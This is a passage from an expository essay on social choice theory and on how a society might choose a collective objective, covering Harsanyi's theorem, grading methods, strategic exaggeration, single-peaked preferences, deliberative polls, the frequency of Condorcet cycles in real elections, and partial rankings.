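Whether people's welfare is comparable depends partly on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, which each person can observe only in themselves, comparisons are hard to justify. If it is resources or what people are able to do, observers can measure it in units that are the same for everyone, such as dollars or years of healthy life. But a society that compares its members by these measures has already decided what counts as doing well, which its citizens were supposed to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of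 Philosophy adds that when welfare has several dimensions, good rules require comparisons between the dimensions as well as between people.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) also arrived at a sum of utilities, but he derived it from assumptions about how people and societies should choose when outcomes are uncertain.

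One way to measure strength of preference is to look at choices that involve risk. Suppose a citizen ranks income first, health second and environment third. We offer the citizen a choice between health for certain and a lottery that gives income with probability *p* and environment otherwise. If the citizen is indifferent when *p* is 0.9, we can give income a utility of 1, environment 0 and health 0.9. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of such a utility.

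Harsanyi's theorem has three assumptions:

1. Every citizen's preferences among lotteries meet these conditions.
2. The collective preferences meet them too.
3. If every citizen is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is Pareto indifference.

Society's utility W is therefore a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also includes a stronger Pareto condition, under which society prefers one lottery to another if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. With this condition, the weights can all be positive.

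A case with two citizens shows why society has to add their utilities. Each citizen gets a utility of 1 from a policy that gives them what they want and 0 from one that does not. One lottery has equal chances of satisfying only citizen 1 or only citizen 2. Another has equal chances of satisfying both or neither. Each citizen has an expected utility of 0.5 in both lotteries and is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. If satisfying nobody is worth 0 to society, then the value of satisfying both citizens must equal the value of satisfying only citizen 1 plus the value of satisfying only citizen 2.

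The general proof uses the same idea. By Pareto indifference, society's expected utility depends only on the citizens' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each citizen's expected utility and society's. The only functions that always preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, and later writers supplied several correct ones.

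In the two-citizen case, the first lottery is certain to satisfy only one citizen, whereas the second always treats them alike. A society that cares about equality could reasonably prefer the second, but Harsanyi's assumptions do not allow it to. The theorem also assumes that citizens agree on the probabilities, and adding up their utilities is harder to justify when they disagree.

Harsanyi's result does not conflict with Sen's, because it concerns one set of preferences at a time and allows the weights to change whenever the preferences do. For the same reason, it leaves open how to choose the weights. Suppose citizen 1 gets a utility of 1 from income and 0 from health, and citizen 2 gets 0 from income and 1 from health. If citizen 1 has a weight of 0.6 and citizen 2 a weight of 0.4, income becomes the objective. Swapping the weights makes health the objective, and both choices satisfy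 all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Giving everyone a weight of one does not settle how much each person counts either, because the weights can be absorbed into the utility functions and the result written as a plain sum, as *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out. Doubling a citizen's weight has the same effect as doubling all of that citizen's utilities, and preferences over lotteries do not fix the size of the unit. *Measure of Morality* obtains equal weights by adding a condition of impartiality, under which exchanging two people's utilities makes no difference to society. This condition is fair only if a unit of utility already means the same for both people. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we had enough facts about people, and would otherwise rest on value judgments.

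Sen also questioned whether these utilities measure welfare. The citizen who would give up health only for a 90% chance of income may value health highly, or may just dislike gambling. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) reply by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, based on the sum of people's utilities. They assume that someone can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Any observer who accepts the conditions must then judge outcomes by a weighted sum of the same utilities. This links the utilities to welfare, but it assumes a utilitarian ranking from the start and leaves the weights undetermined.

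### Rescaling everyone's scores from 0 to 1

The simplest way to fix the unit is to give everyone the same range. Each citizen's favourite option scores 1, their least favourite scores 0, and the others fall in between according to how much the citizen likes them. Society then adds up the scores, and nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers.

Three citizens use this method to choose between health and income. Citizen A prefers health, while B and C prefer income, so income wins 2 to 1. Someone then adds the environment as a third option.

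| | Health | Income | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2 | 0.5 |

Health now wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about health or income and the environment came last. B and C slightly prefer income to health and think the environment is far worse than either. When health and income were the only options, they were the two ends of the scale, so B's and C's slight preferences for income each counted as 1. With the environment at the bottom, each counts as 0.1.

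The new result may well be the better one, since B and C lose little by it and A gains a lot. But it depends on assuming that the distance from best to worst matters equally to all three citizens, and the list of options determines what the best and worst are. A supporter of health could have won by proposing an option that B and C were sure to dislike. The ranking can also change when the list stays the same. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two options tie until people revise their opinion of a third.

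Fixed endpoints, such as those of Merkle's annual ratings, would prevent this but would not make one person's scale comparable with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparing people by how close they come to getting all they want is problematic because some people have expensive tastes and others have adapted their wishes to a hard life. A person who has learned to expect little can report a high rating in circumstances that most people would find miserable.

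### Grades instead of numbers

Citizens could also grade each metric in ordinary words, which would avoid any claim about how far apart the grades are. Society would then rank the metrics by their median grade, the middle one when all of a metric's grades are put in order. In this example, three equal groups have the preferences that produced a majority cycle.

| | Income | Health | Environment |
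|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | excellent | good | poor |
| Group 2 | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Group 3 | poor | terrible | good |
| Median | poor | good | acceptable |

Health comes first, then environment, then income. Medians on a single scale cannot form a cycle. The independence condition needs a small restatement, so that the ranking of two metrics depends only on the grades people give those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that median grading then meets all of Arrow's conditions when the number of people is odd. For example, there is no dictator, because any one person can prefer income while everyone else grades health higher, and health can still have the higher median.

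Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki argue that voters should grade candidates instead of ranking them, and they developed this idea into a voting method called majority judgment. The method uses the remaining grades to break ties between options with the same median. Arrow came to accept that his theorem does not cover grades. In a 2012 interview, he described voters calling one option good and another very good as a possibility "not included in my theorem".

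Median grading does compare people, though, because it treats one citizen's "good" as equal to another's. In *Grading in Groups*, the philosopher Morreau shows how this can mislead, using two graders who assess two job candidates, Jack and Jill. Mr Easy gives a B for any score from 60%, while Ms Measly requires 85% for a B and gives a D for scores as high as 65%. Easy scores Jack's work at 63% and Jill's at 89%, so both get a B. Measly scores Jack's at 88% and Jill's at 64%, so Jack gets a B and Jill gets a D. Jack ends up with better grades even though Jill's average score is higher, at 76.5% against his 75.5%.

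Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its ranking always matches the one we would get by combining the graders' underlying opinions directly. If everyone is known to use the same thresholds for each grade, some sound rules meet Arrow's conditions. If nothing is known about the thresholds, we can learn only an order from a grader's report, because two reports that put the options in the same order are compatible with exactly the same opinions. This is the problem Arrow studied, and Morreau proves that in this case no grading rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions is sound.

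The theorem covers the extreme case of complete ignorance, but real voters know something about each other's language. Expert panels further reduce differences in how their members use grades through training, worked examples and meetings to compare standards. Balinski and Laraki expect debates and media coverage to teach voters what the grades mean, but Morreau doubts this would work in countries as large and diverse as India or the United States. Researchers can correct survey answers for differences in how people use words, but an election official who changed a voter's "excellent" to "good" for the same reason would be tampering with a ballot.

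Differences in standards may do less harm in a large electorate, where harsh and lenient graders could cancel each other out. They can even be useful. If all graders draw the line for a B at 60%, work worth 70% and 80% gets the same grade, but a grader who draws it at 75% separates the two. *Supergrading* (Morreau 2020) shows that a group with diverse standards can rank better than a less diverse group of individually better graders. When Morreau published his theorem, he knew of no study of how often differing thresholds produce false impressions, so it is an open question how serious the problem would be in a vote on metrics.

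### Exaggeration

Citizens can also overstate their preferences when they report them as numbers or grades. In the earlier example of groups that divide 100 points among three metrics, health wins with 114 points, followed by income with 100 and the environment with 86. Group 3 likes health least, and its honest scores are 40 for the environment, 35 for income and 25 for health. If it instead reports 53 for the environment, 47 for income and 0 for health, income wins with 112 points and health drops to 89. Group 3 gets its second choice instead of its last by exaggerating how strongly it prefers one metric to another, while still ranking them in their true order.

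A median is harder to move. In the table of grades, group 3 already grades health terrible, so it cannot lower health's median, and raising its grade for the environment from good to excellent leaves the environment's median at acceptable. Group 1 could lower health's median by grading it terrible, but then the environment, its last choice, would win. Group 3 can still gain by grading income excellent instead of poor. This raises income's median to excellent, so income wins and group 3 again gets its second choice instead of its last. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives little reason to expect a rule that never rewards dishonesty.

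Hall and colleagues suggest replacing people's reports with measurements, which nobody can misstate. The result then depends on how well the designer's model of people's interests matches what those people care about.

### Choices between bundles of well-being

Researchers can measure strength of preference without asking about it directly, by having people choose between packages and working out the weights from their choices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012). They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, including health, freedom of speech and social status. In December 2011 they put hypothetical choices to an online sample of Americans. The main analysis covers about 4,600 of them.

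Each choice had two options that differed in two to six aspects over the next four years. For example, one might offer somewhat better health and the other slightly more financial security. Respondents said whether they preferred an option slightly, somewhat or much. Some choices were personal, while in others respondents imagined a national vote on a policy that would affect everyone. Because a computer picked the aspects at random, the economists could estimate how much each one influenced the answers.

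| Aspect | Personal choices | Votes on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a good, moral person | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | – | 0.39 |
| Low unemployment | – | 0.24 |
| Average income in the nation | – | 0.17 |
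| Total size of the economy | – | 0.12 |

A figure of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifts the average answer by 46% of the response scale. Family well-being had the most influence on personal choices, and freedom from corruption had the most influence on policy votes. The size of the economy had less than a third of the influence of freedom from corruption, so an index weighted by these answers would be very different from GDP.

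The economists present the survey as a demonstration of a method. In their theory, a person's utility depends on a list of aspects, and the weight of each is the extra utility from a little more of it. An index with these weights tracks small changes around a person's present situation. After a large change, a lower index still shows the person is worse off, provided their preferences have a standard shape, but a higher index does not prove they are better off.

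The choices were also hypothetical, and the economists say it is "surely wrong" to assume that such answers reveal true preferences without bias. Social status and power over other people had slightly negative weights, perhaps because respondents described the preferences they would like to have. Many aspects overlap, so an index that included family well-being, family happiness and family relationships might count the same thing three times. The sample was also more educated than the population and had a smaller share of people with very high incomes.

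Comparisons between people remain the main obstacle to a collective objective. Benjamin and colleagues aim to build an index for each individual and leave open how to combine the indices, though they have separately proposed a way of combining preferences over small policy changes. They estimated their published weights by pooling all respondents, which assumes that everyone has the same trade-offs and uses the response scale in the same way. If this is false, people who often answer "much prefer" have more influence on the weights than people who choose milder words. They advise governments to estimate weights for individuals or smaller groups instead, but a society that wants one objective would still have to merge the resulting sets of weights.

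A later study from Israel confirms that the weights differ. In *Preference heterogeneity over the aspects of individual well-being*, Arad, Laufer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a representative sample, using a shorter list of 27 aspects. Preferences varied between demographic groups and with people's current level of well-being. For some aspects, people who already had more cared less about a further improvement. For others they seemed to care more, but Arad and colleagues think this is probably because people's preferences partly determine the level they reach. Someone who values friendship highly, for example, may put more effort into it and end up with more friends.

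Arad and colleagues discuss how to turn their estimates into an index for comparing policies. Since the value of an improvement can depend on how much people already have, a successful policy could make the index used to choose it out of date. Benjamin and colleagues propose that governments repeat the survey regularly, much as statisticians keep collecting new prices, so the collective objective would change as people's lives changed.

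## The view that real disagreements seldom produce cycles

Besides collecting richer information, a society can get around Arrow's theorem by keeping ordinary majority voting and dropping the requirement that it work for every possible combination of preferences. If citizens' actual preferences rarely form a cycle, majority voting will nearly always find an objective that beats every alternative, and the society can treat the exceptions much as it treats tied elections.

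People who take this view need to show that cycles are rare and preferably explain why. Most of the explanation comes from a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948, three years before Arrow's book.

### Black's theorem

Voters' preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite and, in either direction from it, likes options less the further away they are. Voters need to agree only on the order of the options, and their favourites may be at opposite ends of the line. Black showed that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting ranks the options without a cycle. The top option is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are listed in order along the line.

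To prove this, assume for simplicity that no voter is indifferent between two options. Let M be the median voter's favourite, and let X be any option to its left. Voters whose favourite is M prefer M to X. So do voters whose favourite is to the right of M, because M lies between X and their favourite. Together, these voters make up more than half of the total, so M beats X. By symmetry, M also beats every option to its right, so M is the Condorcet winner.

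If M is removed from the list, the remaining options still form a line on which everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Anyone who has lost their favourite now likes one of its neighbours best, and still likes the options on either side less the further away they are. By the same argument, one of the remaining options beats all the rest, and it takes second place. Repeating this step produces a complete ranking in which each option beats every option below it, so there can be no cycle.

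The three groups whose votes on income, health and environment formed a cycle were unusual in that each metric was the last choice of one group. The theorem does not apply to them, because whichever metric is placed in the middle of the line, one group ranks it last, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last.

With an even number of voters, ties can prevent a consistent majority ranking even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks health first, environment second and income third, while another ranks income first, health second and environment third. Both rankings are single-peaked if health is in the middle. Income ties with both health and environment, which in a consistent ranking would imply that health and environment tie too, yet both voters prefer health to environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's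 remedy of adding a "phantom" voter, whose ballot never changes, to make the total odd.

When all profiles are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. There is no dictator as long as nobody is the median voter in every profile.

### Choosing one weight by majority vote

Black's theorem suits an index of two metrics because the possible weights lie on a line. Suppose five voters must decide how much health should count in an index of income and health. Their preferred weights for health are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and income gets the rest. If each voter likes a weight less the further it is from their own, the median, 0.5, beats every other weight in a head-to-head majority vote, including weights that are nobody's first choice, such as 0.55. It beats 0.4 with the votes of those who want 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9,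 and it beats 0.7 with the votes of those who want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5.

We can work out the whole ranking if voters compare proposals only by their distance from the weight they want. The ranking starts with 0.5, followed by 0.4, which beats 0.7 by three votes to two because the voter at 0.5 is closer to 0.4. By the same margin, 0.7 beats 0.2 and 0.2 beats 0.9. Each proposal also beats all those further down, so the majority ranks the five weights consistently even though no two voters want the same one.

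Single-peakedness also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the society asks for everyone's preferred weight and adopts the median, the voter who wants 0.9 gains nothing by asking for 1, since the median stays at 0.5. If it adopted the average instead, the same exaggeration would raise the result from 0.54 to 0.56. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because it assumes that voters may have any preferences. But the median does not reflect how much people care. It would still be 0.5 if the two voters who want more weight on health cared intensely and the other three hardly cared.

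### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

A large population is unlikely to have perfectly single-peaked preferences, because somebody will hold an unusual ranking. However, the political theorist David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. John Dryzek and Christian List developed a similar argument in 2003. List calls the result meta-agreement, meaning that people agree on what the dispute is about but still disagree about the answer.

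*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the process with a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. People first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person decides how much cleanliness is worth paying for and ranks the options by how close they are to that point. Someone who cares mainly about cost will rank coal first and wind last, and an environmentalist will do the opposite. They disagree completely about what to build, but neither ranks gas last, so their disagreement cannot contribute to a cycle.

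Preferences can also become more orderly without this kind of thought. If politicians already arrange the options along one line, citizens may copy the ranking of the party they support. Majority voting would work just as well, but it would be harder to argue that discussion had improved anyone's judgment.

Some critics argue that meta-agreement demands too much of a diverse society, because it requires everyone to treat the same consideration as the one that matters, and people may have good reasons not to. For example, a villager who would accept either of the other two options might dislike wind turbines because they spoil the view, which is a matter of neither cost nor pollution. Riker accepted that a common view of the political dimension would prevent cycles, but expected people to share one only on "issues of minor importance".

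### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and Luskin's study was the first to test whether discussion has this effect. It uses deliberative polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators and put questions to panels of experts and policymakers. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

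The study covers nine polls in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which participants ranked between three and five options on 13 issues. List and colleagues measure how close each set of rankings is to being single-peaked by finding the ordering of options along a line that fits the most participants. The score is S = *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of participants whose rankings fit that line and *n* is the total number of participants. In a simulation of a million random sets of rankings with three options, higher scores made a Condorcet winner more likely.

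With three options, the score cannot fall below two-thirds. Each ranking fits every line except those that put its last choice in the middle. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the voters, so a line with that option in the middle fits at least two-thirds of them. With *k* options and no ties in people's rankings, the minimum is 2ᵏ⁻¹/*k*!, which is one-third for four options and two-fifteenths for five. A score of 0.7, which would be impressive for five options, is therefore almost the lowest possible for three.

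Across the 13 issues, the score rose by 0.10 on average. The largest increase was in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered how far neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue. The options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Before the discussion, 68 of the 132 participants fitted the best line, and afterwards 106 did, so the score rose from 0.52 to 0.80. Half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first and a dispute over the local airport second, and the other half discussed them in the reverse order. In both halves, most or all of the increase came while participants were discussing revenue sharing, which suggests that the discussion caused the increase.

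The effect was larger on issues that had received little public attention. The score rose by an average of 0.14 across the six polls on electricity policy in Texas and the one on revenue sharing. It fell slightly on average across three well-known issues (the Australian head of state, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport). On the issues where the researchers could test factual knowledge, the score also rose more among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend (0.15) than among those who knew less (0.05).

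Participants did not generally come to agree on the answer. List and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. It rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average. Miller, Dryzek and List predicted this result, which rules out the simpler explanation that preferences became more orderly because people converged on one view.

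A public vote on what a society should maximise would presumably attract a lot of attention, and the results for well-known issues are less encouraging. The final scores for the three well-known issues were between 0.65 and 0.81, and each involved three options, for which the minimum is about 0.67 (ties can push the score slightly below it). These scores give little support to List and colleagues' suggestion that everyday debate has already organised people's preferences on such issues. Long public debate had not given the British a common line on the monarchy, for example. Even so, all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so something other than a widely shared line must often be preventing cycles.

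### How often cycles occur

A useful benchmark is how often cycles would occur if every ranking were equally likely. Three voters who rank three options without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle arises only when the voters hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example, one each, or the reverse of those three. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle. The figure rises with the number of voters and approaches 8.8%.

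More options make cycles more likely. In simulations with 25 voters, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is about 8% with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten. These figures are close to a worst case, since the simulated voters' rankings have no pattern.

Riker believed that cycles had affected important decisions in American history. One of his examples was a 1956 bill to give federal money to schools. The House of Representatives adopted Adam Clayton Powell's amendment, which denied the money to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. The House never voted on whether to pass the original bill, but Riker inferred that it would have done so. If he was right, majorities preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended one, and the original to no bill, which is a cycle. Riker also reconstructed a cycle behind the votes of 1846 on the Wilmot Proviso,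 which would have banned slavery in any territory acquired from Mexico.

Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases and many others in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argued that Riker had filled in the missing preferences implausibly, and that almost all the published examples of cycles were mistaken. But Mackie also had to infer what the politicians wanted, so his work casts doubt on Riker's evidence more convincingly than it proves that no cycles occurred. Surveys and ranked ballots are more reliable because they record how people compare options that never faced each other in a vote.

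Until recently, too few real elections had been studied to settle how often cycles occur. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles among 265 elections that earlier studies had examined, a rate of 9.4%. This rate is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle.

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) avoids this problem by analysing every suitable election in an international survey project, which gave it surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers inferred each person's ranking from the ratings. Cycles did not prevent a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They did so in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and that cycle disappeared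 once the researchers weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Cycles can also occur lower down the ranking, so the researchers checked all 8,099 sets of three options and found five cycles, a rate of 0.06%.

They also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents to test whether a slightly different sample would have changed the result. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the new samples contained a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner.

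The Dutch election of 2017 shows why cycles can be unlikely even when the votes are close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 votes, the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8, and D66 narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle, but to help reverse both, a voter would have to prefer GroenLinks to the VVD and the VVD to D66. Only about 5% of respondents had this ranking, because people who like a green party best seldom prefer conservatives to centrists. Most other voters who would help to reverse one result would help to preserve the other.

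Ranked ballots show the same pattern. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, compiled several large sets of them to test a new voting method.

| | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 contests in the first three rows had no Condorcet winner, and ties rather than cycles may explain some of these. Both American exceptions were cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A small change in the last result would have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner.

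About a quarter of the online polls, by contrast, have no Condorcet winner. They come from a free website that anyone can use to hold a vote, and they tend to have many options and few voters. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. Andrew Myers, who runs the website, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. A citizens' panel of a few dozen people choosing from a long list of metrics would be more like these polls than like a national election, so it should expect an occasional cycle.

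Plurality and run-offs can miss the Condorcet winner in real elections too, as they did for the nine citizens. D66 won only 12% of the vote in 2017, so it would have lost a plurality election by a wide margin. Todd and Volić identify Nick Begich as the Condorcet winner in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, although he had the fewest first preferences of the three main candidates and was eliminated before the other two. An option that most people find acceptable can easily have few enthusiastic supporters, and this may be especially true of a compromise metric.

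### From candidates to metrics

These findings are about parties and candidates and may not hold for metrics. Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. People gave lower ratings to parties they saw as further from themselves on a left–right scale, and were less likely to rank a centrist party last than the parties on either side of it. Parties have spent decades teaching voters where they stand on this scale, but nobody has done the same for median income, healthy life years and environmental quality.

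Income, health and the environment have no obvious order along a line. If we put health in the middle, with income and the environment at either end, then no one should rank health last. But a citizen who thinks the health service is already good, and who worries about both wages and rivers, could reasonably do so. Putting another metric in the middle only changes which citizens don't fit. Different views on how much weight to give one metric against another have a natural order, but a list of three or more metrics may not.

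Surveys about national goals raise the same difficulty. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's research on postmaterialism, the idea that richer generations care less about material security, uses a question with four goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart regarded the first two as materialist and the last two as postmaterialist, which suggests a line with one pair at each end. If a person's preferences are single-peaked, their first and second choices must be next to each other on the line. There are four ways to choose one goal from each pair, but only one combination can consist of neighbouring goals, so people who choose any of the other three do not fit. The usual version of the question also asks only for the first two choices, so it does not show how people rank the remaining goals and cannot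 reveal every cycle.

Defenders of majority voting can reply that cycles are rare even when preferences have more than one dimension. In 83% of the elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied, it took two or three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties. These elections still did not produce cycles, because the rankings were far from random. If people who value health also tend to share a view about income and the environment, a vote on metrics could avoid cycles too.

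Whether such patterns exist depends on what people are ranking. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of rankings, including the results of Formula 1 races and the Tour de France, and treats each set as an election. Overall, 86% of the sets have an option that beats every other. Among the sets that rank cities, only 37% do, and another 28% have an option that ties with at least one rival but loses to none. In the remaining sets, about a third, every option loses to at least one other. The low rates in political elections may therefore not apply to every subject, though these data do not show how citizens would rank a list of metrics.

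Three of the Texas polls in List and colleagues' study provide more direct evidence. In these polls, the electricity companies SWEPCO, CPL and WTU asked participants to rank broad goals as well as particular policies. The goals included low costs, environmental quality, jobs and a reliable supply, so the task was quite similar to choosing an objective for a society.

| Company | Number of goals | Share fitting the best line, before and after | Condorcet winner before | Condorcet winner after |
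|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | 5 | 24%, 36% | using renewable resources | not depending on any one resource |
| CPL | 4 | 44%, 58% | using renewable resources | environmental quality |
| WTU | 5 | 24%, 33% | meeting everyone's basic needs | adequate present and future supply |

The critics are right that goals are hard to arrange along a single line. Even after a weekend of discussion, about two-thirds of participants in the five-goal polls had rankings that did not fit the best such line. Yet every poll had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion, so a majority vote could have chosen an objective without a cycle at the top. Three polls in one state are too few to show how often a Condorcet winner would exist, especially with more goals or a more divided public.

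In all three polls the winner changed after the discussion. The new choice may have been better, since the participants had learned a good deal about electricity. But a company following the majority would have adopted one objective after the first interviews and another after the weekend.

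## The view that a society needs no single target

Some theorists accept Arrow's theorem but reply that nobody needs a complete ranking, one that covers every pair of options, to govern. A society could keep several metrics, use them to discard the worse policies, and choose among the rest in some other way. Similarly, an electricity company that wants low costs and clean air can reject a plan that is both more expensive and dirtier than another without deciding which goal matters more.

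### Comparisons that hold under every acceptable weight

Amartya Sen first worked out this idea for comparisons between people. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He illustrated the cases in between with Nero, who in legend played music while Rome burned. Nobody knows exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with another Roman's suffering, but on any sensible comparison the city lost more than he gained. Sen therefore let the weight on each person's welfare vary within a set. One state of society ranks above another only if its weighted total is higher for every choice of weights in the set. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of states unranked.

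The same method works for the weights of an index. Suppose four policies have the following scores out of ten, and citizens agree only that health's weight should be between 0.3 and 0.6, with the remaining weight on income.

| Policy | Income | Health | Index if health's weight is 0.3 | Index if health's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
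| D | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

If *w* is the weight on health, A scores 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 8 − 6*w*, B scores 5 + *w* and C scores 4 + *w*. B scores one point more than C at every weight, so society can discard C. A beats B when 8 − 6*w* > 5 + *w*, or when *w* is below 3/7 (about 0.43). Citizens accept weights both above and below 3/7, so the choice between A and B remains undecided.

Citizens could reject C without agreeing on any weights, because B is better on both metrics. Rejecting D depends on the agreed range. D is better than B for health, and anyone who gave health more than two-thirds of the weight would prefer it. No acceptable weight is that high, so society can discard D as well. It is enough to check the two ends of the range, because each score changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so a policy that scores higher than another at both 0.3 and 0.6 also scores higher everywhere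 in between.

Leaving A and B unranked is different from calling them a tie. A and C are also unranked, since C scores higher than A once health's weight exceeds 4/7. If unranked meant tied, A would tie with both B and C, so B and C would tie with each other, but B is clearly better than C.

In his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes optimal options, which are at least as good as every other, from maximal options, which no other option beats. A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen thinks sound reasoning can stop there, though many people feel that a further argument is needed to show which is best. He has often told the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. Either haystack would have been a reasonable choice, and both were better than starving.

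Partial rankings can also accommodate disagreement about fairness. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that a complete ranking is often too demanding in practice, for example in a pandemic, when people disagree about how much inequality matters. In the earlier example, income gave the two citizens 16 and 0, and health gave them 4 and 9. A third objective that gave them 3 and 7 would be worse than health both in total and in what the worst-off person gets. Utilitarians and followers of Rawls could agree to reject it while still disagreeing about the other two.

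How much a partial ranking settles depends on how far people already agree. If the acceptable range runs from the lowest weight any citizen wants to the highest, one person with an unusual view can block a comparison. A single citizen who wanted health to have a weight of 0.7 would prevent society from ruling out policy D. If each weight from 0 to 1 had at least one supporter, society could rule out only C. This is close to the oligarchy Gibbard described, with every citizen as a member who holds a veto. Society could ignore the most extreme tenth of weights at each end, but it would then have to agree on the cutoff.

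Hanson's betting markets could work with a range of weights. Traders would bet on two measures of welfare, one giving health a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.6, and a proposal would become law only if traders in both markets expected it to raise welfare. Neither A nor B could then replace the other, so whichever was already law would stay in place.

### Giving reasons for a choice

The political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn study choices like the one between A and B, where the criteria conflict and no ranking resolves the conflict. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), they draw almost the opposite conclusion to Riker's from the impossibility theorems. If a society's goals always combined into one clear ranking, officials could calculate the right policy and democratic institutions would have little to do. Because the goals do not always combine this way, somebody has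 to make a trade-off, and a legitimate government owes people an explanation of it. Patty and Penn think that legislatures, courts and agencies exist partly to explain these trade-offs, through procedures that make the competing considerations public.

The argument applies even when one person decides. A minister who judges policies by income, health and environment has three rankings to combine, one for each metric. Arrow's theorem applies to these rankings just as it applies to those of three voters.

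Patty and Penn show that a justified choice always exists, although not every choice is justified. In the majority cycle described earlier, a legislature that adopts income can explain that it set environment aside because health beat environment, and then chose income because income beat health. It could defend health or environment in the same way. But if the list also included leisure, and leisure lost to all three, the legislature could not defend choosing leisure, because no series of majority comparisons would end there.

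This is a weaker standard than many people would want for a collective objective. All three metrics in the cycle pass, and whichever one the legislature adopts, two-thirds of citizens prefer a particular alternative. Riker could fairly object that whoever controls the agenda picks the metric first and explains it afterwards. Even so, having to explain the decision limits that person's power. They cannot get leisure adopted, and they must say publicly which comparison they relied on, so their opponents can hold them to it in later decisions.

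### Asking people what to measure

Three public bodies have asked people what measures of progress should cover, and none has turned the answers into a single official index.

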